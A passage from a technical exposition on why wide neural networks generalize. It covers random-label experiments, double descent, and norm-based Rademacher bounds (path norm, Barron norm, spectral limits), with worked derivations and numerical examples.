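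Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the wider networks did better only because they could approximate the right answer more closely. They trained a network with four hidden units on all the MNIST images, including the test images, and then changed every label that disagreed with its output. Four units could now label every image correctly, so adding more could not improve the approximation. When they trained new networks on 2,000 of the relabelled images, the test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where the training error reached zero. It also fell with width when they randomly changed 5% of the labels. They suggested that training tends to find networks that are simple in some sense, perhaps those with a small norm.

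Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, widened the layer much further, in 13 steps from 8 to 32,768 units. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks with 128 units reached zero training error, and much wider networks had even lower test error. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 full-size training images, $\sqrt{p/n}$ rises from 2.8 at 128 units to 45 at 32,768.

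### Training on random labels

The same networks can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They left the training settings unchanged. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks, meaning that they apply the same small filters all over the image. The other two had ordinary hidden layers of 512 units. These are the errors without data augmentation or any penalty on the weights:

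| Network | Parameters | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

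The networks trained on random labels had an error of about 90% on new images, which is what guessing gives. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network still got 95% of its random training labels right.

Any bound whose value depends only on the class of networks, the images and $n$ has the same value in both runs. If it holds for every distribution of labels, it must cover the random-label run, where the gap is about 90 percentage points, so its value must be about 0.9 or more. A bound that large is useless for the Inception network trained on true labels, whose gap is 14 points.

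Rademacher complexity leads to the same conclusion, because it measures how well a class fits random signs. With two labels, a network that gets a share $e$ of the signs wrong has a correlation of $1-2e$ with them, which would be 0.986 for an error of 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they expect the same result for related problems with two. A single draw of signs is nearly enough to estimate the average, because changing one sign moves the best correlation by at most $2/n$. For $n=50{,}000$, McDiarmid's inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the complexity is at most 0.011 below the best correlation on that draw. If the result does carry over to two classes, the complexity is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound on the true error is vacuous.

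For a wide enough layer, a proof can replace the experiment. Zhang and colleagues give a construction with $n$ hidden units that fits any labels on $n$ distinct inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j\max(0,\,a\cdot x-b_j).$$

1. Choose a direction $a$ for which the numbers $a\cdot x_i$ are all different, and sort the inputs by these numbers.
2. Place each threshold $b_j$ just below the $j$-th number and above the one before it. The first input then turns on only the first unit, the second input turns on the first two, and so on.
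3. Choose $u_1$ to give the first input its label, then $u_2$ to give the second input its label, and continue to the end. Later choices don't disturb earlier outputs.

This construction needs many more units than Baum's bumps, but it doesn't need points in general position. At width $n$ and with no limit on the weights, the complexity is therefore exactly 1 for any sample of distinct inputs. In the experiment, ordinary training finds such fits with 512 units instead of 50,000.

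A useful bound has to give different values for the two runs. One way is to use a smaller class that contains the network trained on true labels but excludes those that fit random ones. The limits on this class must depend on what training produced from the particular labels, for example through the norms of the final weights, and the series of norm limits described earlier allows for this. Assuming that training reaches only a small set of simple functions isn't enough. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that such a set would have a small gap between training and test error. Random labels can't be predicted, so the training error on them would have been high.

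The other way is to use properties of the training method, but these must also depend on the labels. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one example can change the trained function in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues object that it has the same value for true and random labels.

There is some evidence that limiting the weights can prevent a network from fitting random labels while still letting it learn from true ones. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet could no longer fit the random labels, but it still classified 77% of test images correctly after training on the true labels. The Inception network and the networks with ordinary hidden layers fitted random labels even with weight decay, so the penalty in the experiment was too weak to prevent this for them.

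### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a network gets wider. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images by minimizing the squared error. Each image has ten target outputs, one for each digit, so there were 40,000 numbers to match. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

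The pattern is easier to analyse when the hidden weights stay at random values and only the output weights are trained. Belkin and colleagues trained such models on 10,000 images and found that test error peaked at 10,000 random hidden features, where the model did no better than guessing. Models with well over 10,000 features had lower test error than the best model with fewer than 10,000.

Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $N$ independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and training picks the best fit, or the one with the smallest weights if several fit perfectly. Label noise with variance $s^2$ then adds this much to the expected squared test error:

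$$s^2\frac{N}{n-N-1}\ \text{ if } N<n-1,\qquad s^2\frac{n}{N-n-1}\ \text{ if } N>n+1.$$

With 100 examples, the noise contributes about $s^2$ at 50 features, $98s^2$ at 98, $100s^2$ at 102 and $0.11s^2$ at 1,000. When $N=n$, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With more features there are many perfect fits, and training can choose one with small weights. Belkin and colleagues show the same effect with ten data points, where the scaled norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 random ReLU features to about 159 with 4,000.

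A smaller norm doesn't always mean a smaller test error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST images before computing a smallest-norm fit, the norm rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in deeper networks, including ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network whose width is its number of filters. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error only levelled off near the threshold. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. More noise made the peak higher and moved it to wider networks, because fitting wrong labels takes more capacity. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked even with clean labels. They think noise matters because it makes the task harder for the model to represent.

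Because the peak moves with label noise, its position can't depend only on the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity of the class, neither of which depends on the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues instead define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that behaviour is unusual where this number is close to $n$. They chose the tolerance for "nearly zero" by hand, and they don't know how wide the critical region around $n$ should be.

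In most work from 2025 and 2026, the test error falls beyond the threshold, but the peak depends on the details of training. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports results for MNIST networks of many widths, trained on data sets of several sizes. The error fell steadily after the networks had fitted the training data, with no peak before that. In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks whose units square their inputs, a sharp peak appeared as the regularization became weaker. The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent, perhaps because people train these models with regularization or stop early. A sweep over widths can also miss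 the peak, which covers only a narrow range of widths.

### When more width hurts

Near the threshold, a somewhat wider network can have higher test error than a narrower one. Stopping training early usually removes this effect, although Nakkiran and colleagues still saw a peak in test error for ResNets on CIFAR-100 even with the best stopping time.

Test loss can also rise again at large widths, after the second descent. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that this happens when there is enough label noise relative to the amount of data, in which case a medium width is best. They call the rise the final ascent. With 60% of MNIST labels wrong, it appeared in one-hidden-layer networks trained on a twentieth of the data but not in those trained on half. In a simplified linear model, they trace it to the part of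 the variance caused by label noise, which can keep growing with width but shrinks with more data.

Stronger weight decay made the final ascent more pronounced, because it helped medium-sized networks most. For ResNet34s trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test loss showed double descent at a weight decay of 0.0005 and the final ascent at 0.001. The 5% noise in the 2014 experiments may have been too little to produce the final ascent.

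Test error can also rise at large widths because of poorly chosen training settings. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes networks with one hidden layer whose test error on 784-dimensional inputs fell as the width grew from 50 to 1,000 units, then rose at larger widths, although the wider networks still reached zero training error. Training with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes through the data brought the test error back down. Comparing widths at one fixed setting may therefore mix the effect of width with the effect of a learning rate that suits some widths better than others.

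### Small values and the right direction

These measurements allow two tests of a bound. One is whether its value is small, and the other, Nagarajan's milder test, is whether it rises and falls with the measured gap. A bound that grows with width can still be true, since an upper limit doesn't have to follow the quantity it limits, but it can't explain why the gap shrinks.

Bounds based on parameter counts are above 1 for wide networks and grow with width. Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds below 1 for networks trained on MNIST, but Neyshabur and colleagues noted in 2018 that those bounds rose with network size. The 2018 paper's own bound, for networks with one hidden layer, fell as the width grew to 32,768 units. But its capacity term was still much larger than the number of training examples, so the bound on the error rate was far above 1.

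A decrease with width is weak evidence in a bound's favor by itself, because $1/h$ also decreases with width and isn't a bound on anything. A quantity that always decreases with width also can't follow a test error that first rises to a peak. It is therefore better to compare a bound with the measured gap on both sides of the threshold and at several levels of label noise.

At least one measure of complexity changes direction at the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses on given inputs. On CIFAR-10, the estimate for training inputs kept rising with model size, while the estimate for test inputs fell past the threshold, along with the test error. This measure describes a trained network but doesn't bound its error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to error bounds that can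 follow double descent, because larger networks past the threshold can fit the data about equally well and still be easier to compress.

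## Bounding the gap by the size of the weights

Limiting the size of the weights excludes from the class the steep bumps that can fit any labels. For one hidden layer, this leads to a bound with no $h$ in its formula. The bound is useful for wide networks only if their weights are small by the measure it uses.

### Linear predictors

The simplest case has no hidden units. Take the functions $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$, and suppose that every input has length at most $R$. For given random signs, the best $w$ points in the direction of the vector $\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$ and has the full length $B$. The complexity of the class is therefore

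$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|\le B} w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big]=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big\|.$$

The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. Squaring the sum produces terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$. Two different signs agree as often as they disagree, so the terms with $i\neq j$ average to zero. This leaves $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le nR^2$, and

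$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The sum behaves like a random walk, which after $n$ steps of length $R$ is typically about $R\sqrt n$ from its start, in any number of dimensions. With $B=10$, $R=1$ and 60,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.041, whether there are 784 inputs or a million. At a margin threshold of 1, this adds 0.082 to the bound on the true error. The corresponding VC term was 0.37 for 784 inputs, and it grows with the number of inputs.

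The bound can still depend on the input dimension $d$ through $R$. An image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1 can have length up to $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST, so experimenters often rescale all images to length 1.

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) take the bound for linear predictors as their model for a bound on networks. They point out that a single ReLU unit has the same rate, $BR/\sqrt n$.

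### Weight size instead of network size

In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, Bartlett (1998) argued that the size of the weights can matter more than the size of the network. An earlier conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the main theorems. They concern sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth, bounded function of their input.

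Limiting the size of the output weights doesn't lower the VC dimension, because dividing all of them by a thousand changes no predicted label. Bartlett therefore used the fat-shattering dimension. A class $\gamma$-shatters a set of points if each point $x_i$ can be given a level $r_i$ such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least $\gamma$ above $r_i$ at each point labelled $+1$ and at least $\gamma$ below $r_i$ at each point labelled $-1$. The fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest set that the class $\gamma$-shatters.

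Rademacher complexity can be used to bound the fat-shattering dimension. If a class $\gamma$-shatters $m$ points with levels $r_i$, then for every choice of signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$ it contains a function with $\sigma_i(f(x_i)-r_i)\ge\gamma$ at every point. The terms $\sigma_i r_i$ average to zero over random signs, so the complexity on those points is at least $\gamma$. For linear predictors with weight norm at most $B$ and input norm at most $R$, the complexity is at most $BR/\sqrt m$, and therefore $m\le(BR/\gamma)^2$. With $B=10$ and $R=\gamma=1$, at most 100 points can be $\gamma$-shattered, whatever the input dimension.

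For networks with one hidden layer, Bartlett limited the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering each unit to $A$ and the size of each input coordinate to $b$. The fat-shattering dimension is then at most of order $b^2A^6\log d/\gamma^4$, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many hidden units the network has. The true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma/16$.

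Minimizing squared error tends to keep that share small. With targets of $+1$ and $-1$, every example with a margin below 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error. If the mean squared error is 0.02, at most 8% of the examples can have a margin below 0.5.

The constants in this early theorem are large. With 60,000 examples, the extra term is below 1 only if the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma/16$ is at most about 100. For linear predictors on 784 inputs with $B=10$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the dimension at scale $1/16$ can be 784, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The Rademacher bound for the same predictors is 0.082 plus a small last term. Rademacher complexity also leads to a simpler proof and a smaller bound for networks.

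### One hidden layer, line by line

Write $\varphi(t)=\max(0,t)$ for the ReLU, and take the network without biases, $f(x)=\sum_j u_j\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$. Its path norm is

$$\sum_{j=1}^h|u_j|\,\|w_j\|.$$

Let $\mathcal F_\kappa$ be the class of all such networks, of any width, with a path norm of at most $\kappa$. (To include hidden biases, one can add an input that always equals 1, which raises $R$ to $\sqrt{R^2+1}$.)

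1. **Pull out the lengths.** The ReLU is homogeneous: $\varphi(ct)=c\,\varphi(t)$ for every $c\ge0$. So with $v_j=w_j/\|w_j\|$, a vector of length 1,
$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^h u_j\|w_j\|\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi(v_j\cdot x_i)\Big).$$
Units with $w_j=0$ contribute nothing and can be dropped.

2. **Replace the sum over units by the best single unit.** A weighted sum is at most the total absolute weight times the largest absolute term. The total absolute weight here is the path norm, so
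$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\le\kappa\,\sup_{\|v\|\le1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi(v\cdot x_i)\Big|.$$

3. **Remove the absolute value.** The largest absolute value is at most the largest value of the sum plus the largest value of its negative, since $v=0$ makes both at least zero. Flipping all the signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the two have the same average, and this step costs a factor of 2.

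4. **Remove the ReLU.** The contraction lemma, proved below, gives
$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|v\|\le1}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi(v\cdot x_i)\le\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|v\|\le1}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,v\cdot x_i.$$

5. **Apply the linear bound.** The right side is $n$ times the complexity of linear predictors with $B=1$, so it is at most $R\sqrt n$.

Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S(\mathcal F_\kappa)\le\frac{2\kappa R}{\sqrt n}.$$

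Step 2 removes the width by replacing a sum over $h$ units with a supremum over one unit vector $v$. The step is exact, because a network can put its entire path norm on the best single unit. The class of one-unit networks with path norm at most $\kappa$ therefore has exactly the same Rademacher complexity as the class of million-unit networks with the same limit. The wider class contains many more functions, but none of them correlates better with the random signs than the best one-unit network does.

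The contraction lemma used in step 4 is the one that handled the ramp loss earlier. To prove it for a function $\psi$ with Lipschitz constant $\ell$, treat one example at a time. Hold all the signs except $\sigma_1$ constant, and let $A(f)$ be the part of the sum that comes from the other examples. Averaging over the two values of $\sigma_1$ gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,g}\big[A(f)+A(g)+\psi(f(x_1))-\psi(g(x_1))\big]\le\tfrac12\sup_{f,g}\big[A(f)+A(g)+\ell\,|f(x_1)-g(x_1)|\big].$$

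Exchanging $f$ and $g$ doesn't change $A(f)+A(g)$, so we can order them to make the difference nonnegative and drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over $\sigma_1$ of $\sup_f[A(f)+\sigma_1\ell f(x_1)]$, in which $\psi$ no longer applies to the first example. Repeating the argument removes $\psi$ from the other examples. The ReLU has $\ell=1$, so removing it adds no factor to the bound.

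Steps 3 to 5 lose only a little. Since $t=\varphi(t)-\varphi(-t)$, the linear class has at most twice the complexity of a single ReLU unit. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine this identity with a lower bound on the length of random sums. If all inputs have length $R$, this shows that the complexity of $\mathcal F_\kappa$ is at least $\kappa R/(2\sqrt{2n})$. The upper bound is about 5.7 times this, so a better proof could improve the constant but not the dependence on $\kappa$, $R$ or $n$.

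Together with the ramp loss, the bound on the true error is

$$E(f)\le\hat E_\gamma(f)+\frac{4\kappa R}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most $A$ and every $w_j$ has length at most $A$, the path norm is at most $A^2$ and the middle term grows like $A^2/\gamma$. Bartlett's bound for sigmoid networks grows like $A^3/\gamma^2$.

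### The path norm and the Frobenius norm

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the path norm into a product of two more familiar norms:

$$\sum_{j=1}^h|u_j|\,\|w_j\|\le\Big(\sum_{j=1}^h u_j^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^h\|w_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}=\|u\|\,\|W\|_F.$$

So the complexity is also at most $2\|u\|\,\|W\|_F R/\sqrt n$. This bound is never smaller than the path-norm bound, and it can be much larger. In an example from Lei and Xie, all $h$ output weights equal $1/\sqrt h$, but only one hidden unit has nonzero input weights. The path norm is then smaller than the product $\|u\|\,\|W\|_F$ by a factor of $\sqrt h$, because the output weights of the other units add nothing to it.

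Multiplying $w_j$ by 10 and dividing $u_j$ by 10 changes the Frobenius product but not the function or the path norm. If we rescale every unit until $|u_j|=\|w_j\|$, the two factors in the product become equal and the product falls to the path norm.

This also explains what weight decay does in such a network. For each unit, $\tfrac12(u_j^2+\|w_j\|^2)$ is at least $|u_j|\,\|w_j\|$, with equality when $|u_j|=\|w_j\|$. A unit with $|u_j|=1$ and $\|w_j\|=4$ contributes 8.5 to the penalty, but after rescaling both sizes to 2 it contributes 4 and computes the same function. Minimizing the sum of squared weights for a given function therefore amounts to minimizing its path norm. Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), relates this penalty to "convex neural networks", in which the penalty applies to the output weights of an unlimited number of normalized units.

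*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced path regularization, the more general idea behind the name "path norm". Path regularization multiplies the weights along every path from an input to the output and combines the absolute values of the products. Adding these absolute values gives a version that uses the sum of the absolute entries of $w_j$ instead of its length. The version with lengths is never larger and suits inputs of limited length.

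### Inserting the norm measured after training

To insert the path norm of a trained network, one proves the bound for a series of limits on $\kappa$, as described earlier. Lei and Xie use the levels $r=1,2,3,\dots$ and give level $r$ a failure probability of $\delta/(r(r+1))$. Since $1/(r(r+1))=1/r-1/(r+1)$, these probabilities add up to exactly $\delta$. By the union bound, all the levels hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. One then measures the path norm, rounds it up to the next whole number $r$, and uses that level. At a margin threshold of 1, the gap between the true error and $\hat E_1(f)$ is at most

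$$\frac{4rR}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2r(r+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a network trained on 13,007 examples of length 1 has a path norm of 12.8. The norm rounds up to $r=13$, and with $\delta=0.05$ the bound is $0.456+0.055$, or about 0.51. If the levels doubled instead (2, 4, 8 and so on), the norm would round up to 16 and the bound would be 0.61. Whole-number levels round the norm up by less, and dividing $\delta$ among more levels adds little to the bound, since even at $r=818$ the second term is only 0.077.

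The proof still works if $R$ is the root mean square length of the training inputs instead of the largest length, because Step 5 uses only the sum of the squared lengths. This small refinement keeps one unusually bright image from having much effect on the bound.

### How width returns through the norms

With $\kappa$ fixed, the bound has no dependence on width. It is a different matter whether $\kappa$ stays fixed as the network gets wider.

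One way for width to return is through the definition of the class. Suppose it limits each unit separately, with $|u_j|\le0.1$ and $\|w_j\|\le1$. The path norm can then be as large as $0.1h$, which is 6.4 at 64 units and about 26,000 at 262,144. Bartlett's limit on the total of the absolute output weights doesn't have this problem, because adding units doesn't raise the total. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* shows more generally that limits on the weights entering each unit give size-independent control only if they apply to the sum of absolute values. (Limits on spectral norms are also too weak, as the next section explains.)

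Width can also return through the numbers one measures. Training starts from random weights, and a common choice is Kaiming initialization, which draws every weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. Hidden weights then have variance $2/d$ and output weights have variance $2/h$. For large $d$ and $h$ the norms are easy to work out:

- Each $w_j$ has length of about $\sqrt{d\cdot 2/d}=\sqrt2$, so $\|W\|_F$ is about $\sqrt{2h}$.
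- The output vector has length $\|u\|$ of about $\sqrt{h\cdot2/h}=\sqrt2$, so the Frobenius product is about $2\sqrt h$.
- The average of $|u_j|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt{2/h}$. Multiplying by $\sqrt2$ and summing over $h$ units gives a path norm of about $1.6\sqrt h$.

Both grow like the square root of the width. The path norm is only 20% smaller, since all the hidden units have nearly the same length and Cauchy–Schwarz loses only what comes from the variation in $|u_j|$. With $R=1$ and $n=13{,}007$, the values before training are:

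| Hidden units $h$ | Path norm | Frobenius product | Complexity bound, path norm | Complexity bound, Frobenius | Gap bound, Frobenius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.8 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | 51 | 64 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 262,144 | 817 | 1,024 | 14 | 18 | 36 |

At a margin threshold of 1, the gap bound is twice the complexity, ignoring the small last term. It passes 1 at about 200 hidden units for the Frobenius version and about 320 for the path norm. At these weights, the new bound grows like $\sqrt h$, as the parameter-counting bound does, but with a better constant.

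The path norm grows with width even though the untrained network's outputs stay about the same size. For an input of length 1, the output has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/d}$ at any width, or 0.044 for $d = 1{,}024$ pixels. Contributions from positive and negative output weights nearly cancel, but the path norm adds up their absolute values. At 262,144 hidden units, it would allow outputs as large as 817.

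The bound can still separate true labels from random ones when the weights are small enough. A class that can fit every pattern of random labels with a margin of 1 has a complexity of at least 1. The path-norm bound implies that such a class must allow a path norm of at least $\sqrt n/(2R)$, which is 57 for 13,007 images of length 1. So if training on the true labels ends with a path norm well below 57, a class just large enough to contain the trained network can't fit all random labels. But under Kaiming initialization, a network with about 1,300 units has a path norm above 57 before training begins.

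The sizes in the table match an experiment by Lei and Xie, who trained networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They used Kaiming initialization and 13,007 MNIST images, each resized to 1,024 pixels and then scaled to length 1. They evaluated nine bounds with all their constants, including their own and the one from the ordinary path norm. Only their own bound, which measures the path norm from the initial weights instead of from zero, stayed below 1 at every width.

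### Infinite width and norms on functions

*Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the path norm is defined for a set of weights, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, two units with the same $w$ of length 1 and output weights of 5 and $-5$ cancel exactly, so the network outputs zero everywhere but has a path norm of 10. To get a property of the function itself, we can take the smallest path norm among all networks of any width that compute it.

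Some functions need infinitely many units, so the definition replaces the sum by an integral. After rescaling, each unit is a direction $v$ of length 1 with a weight $u_j\|w_j\|$, and the weights can be spread over all directions:

$$f(x)=\int\varphi(v\cdot x)\,d\mu(v).$$

Here $\mu$ assigns positive or negative weight to sets of directions. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest total absolute weight of any $\mu$ that represents $f$. A finite network corresponds to a $\mu$ concentrated on at most $h$ directions, so its path norm is an upper bound on the variation norm of the function it computes.

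E, Ma and Wu define the closely related Barron norm in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019). They write a network as an average over its units instead of a sum, then generalize this average to an expectation over randomly drawn units. A unit's size is its absolute output weight times the sum of the absolute values of its input weights and bias. The Barron norm of a function is the smallest expected unit size over all ways of writing the function as such an expectation. For ReLUs, it equals the variation norm when both norms measure input weights the same way.

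Two theorems connect this norm to finite networks. If $f$ has Barron norm $Q$, then for every width $h$ some network with a path norm of at most $2Q$ approximates $f$ with a mean squared error of at most $3Q^2/h$. For $Q=10$, 30,000 units are therefore enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1, in any number of dimensions. Conversely, if a sequence of networks with path norms of at most $Q$ converges to a continuous function, that function has a Barron norm of at most $Q$, even if the networks' widths grow without limit.

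The complexity bound also holds in the limit, because step 2 works for an integral as it does for a sum. E and colleagues obtain $2Q\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ for inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. Their formula contains $\ln d$ instead of $R$ because they measure a vector of input weights by the sum of its absolute entries instead of its length. For 784 pixels, the factor $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$ is 3.8, while $R$ can be 28. However, the sum of a vector's absolute entries can be up to 28 times its length, so which bound is smaller depends on whether the hidden units use few pixels or many.

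For one-dimensional inputs, a path norm that leaves out biases equals the total amount by which the function's slope changes, apart from a correction for functions that keep sloping at both ends. The bump used earlier to fit arbitrary labels goes from slope 0 to $1/\tau$, then to $-1/\tau$, then back to 0, for a total change of $4/\tau$. No network of any width can produce the same bump with a smaller path norm, so a limit on the norm rules out narrow bumps.

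*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) extends this approach to deep networks by building function classes layer by layer. The first class contains linear functions with bounded weights and biases. Each later class contains weighted sums of ReLUs applied to functions from the previous class, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and all limits of such sums. A function's norm is the smallest factor by which the class must be scaled to include it. For a finite network, this norm is at most the deep path norm, which is computed by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path and adding the products over all paths.

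For ReLU networks with $L$ layers, counting the output layer, functions of norm at most 1 have a complexity of at most

$$2C\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(d+1)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on the inputs and the limits in the first layer. No width appears for any layer, and the dependence on depth is mild. With 784 inputs, going from 2 layers to 100 multiplies the bound by about three. The proof adapts one by Golowich and colleagues, who had already reached this rate for ReLU networks. The new part is that the bound now applies to a true norm on functions. The sum of squared weights doesn't provide one for more than two layers. Doubling every weight in a network without biases multiplies its output by $2^L$ but the sum of squares only by 4.

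Nakhleh and Nowak also extend the theory to units that are not homogeneous. Step 1 fails for GELU, a common smooth relative of the ReLU, because stretching its input changes the shape of its output. Nakhleh and Nowak therefore include every stretched version of the unit in the class and count each toward the norm in proportion to its steepness. The resulting norm is within constant factors of the ReLU norm, although their estimate of one of these factors grows like $1.516^L$.

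For one-dimensional inputs, extra ReLU layers provably enlarge the class by no more than a fixed factor, whatever the depth. Deep networks with a limited norm therefore cannot oscillate rapidly along any straight line through the input space. Deep networks can produce rapid oscillations with few units, but only if the weights of successive layers multiply to a large norm.

Another of their theorems shows that if training a network with one hidden layer minimizes the loss on $n$ examples plus a penalty proportional to the function norm, some network with at most $n$ hidden units is a best solution among functions of all widths, including infinite width. Adding units can't raise the smallest norm needed to fit the data, since the extra units can have zero weights, and adding units beyond $n$ doesn't lower it. Fitting the data therefore doesn't require the $\sqrt h$ growth in the table, which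 comes from the random starting weights.

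## Which norm limits remove the dependence on width

The bound for one hidden layer does not depend on $h$ once we fix the path norm or the Frobenius norm, but both norms grow like $\sqrt h$ in a network with random starting weights. With 262,144 hidden units, 1,024 inputs and Kaiming initialization, the hidden matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 724 and a spectral norm of only about 24. Replacing the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm would therefore make the bound about 30 times smaller, but no such bound exists for ReLU networks in general. Proving this requires a lower bound showing that the class becomes richer with width at a fixed spectral norm.

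### What the lower bound should measure

A lower bound on Rademacher complexity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the complexity grows with the size of the outputs even when the functions are trivial. For example, the class of constant functions with values between $-M$ and $M$ has complexity of about $0.8M/\sqrt n$. This grows without limit as $M$ increases, although each function gives every input the same label. Under a bounded loss such as the ramp loss, increasing outputs that are already large does not change the loss.

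The fat-shattering dimension avoids this problem because it counts only points that the class can label in every way with a margin of $\gamma$ around some level. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) uses one common level for all points. This requirement is harder to satisfy than the earlier definition, which allowed each point its own level, so the paper's lower bounds hold under both definitions.

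The fat-shattering dimension of the constant functions is at most 1, however large $M$ is. For linear predictors, it is of order $\min\{d,(BR/\gamma)^2\}$. With 784 inputs, $B=1{,}000$ and $R=\gamma=1$, this is about 784, whereas reducing the Rademacher complexity to 1 could take a million examples. If the distribution can be anything, the number of examples that any learning method needs for accuracy $\gamma$ grows at least in proportion to the fat-shattering dimension.

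Several earlier lower bounds show that a network's outputs, and with them the Rademacher complexity, can grow like the product of the layers' spectral norms. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that these results don't cover bounded losses or networks whose spectral norms are about 1.

### A spectral limit is not enough

Take networks $f(x)=u\cdot\varphi(Wx)$ with $h$ hidden units, where $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. Limit the output weights to $\|u\|\le a$, the hidden matrix to $\|W\|_2\le B$ and the inputs to length $R$. Vardi and colleagues prove that with ReLUs this class can $\gamma$-shatter

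$$c\,\frac{(aBR)^2\,h}{\gamma^2}$$

points, where $c$ is a universal constant. The number of examples needed therefore grows linearly with the width, even though both norm limits stay fixed. The theorem has three conditions:

- The input dimension must be high enough. The proof uses inputs at right angles to one another, so $d$ has to be at least the number of points.
- The number of points must exceed a constant times $h$, plus terms that don't depend on width. For a wide network, this means that $\gamma$ must be below a fixed fraction of $aBR$, which is the largest output that the limits allow.
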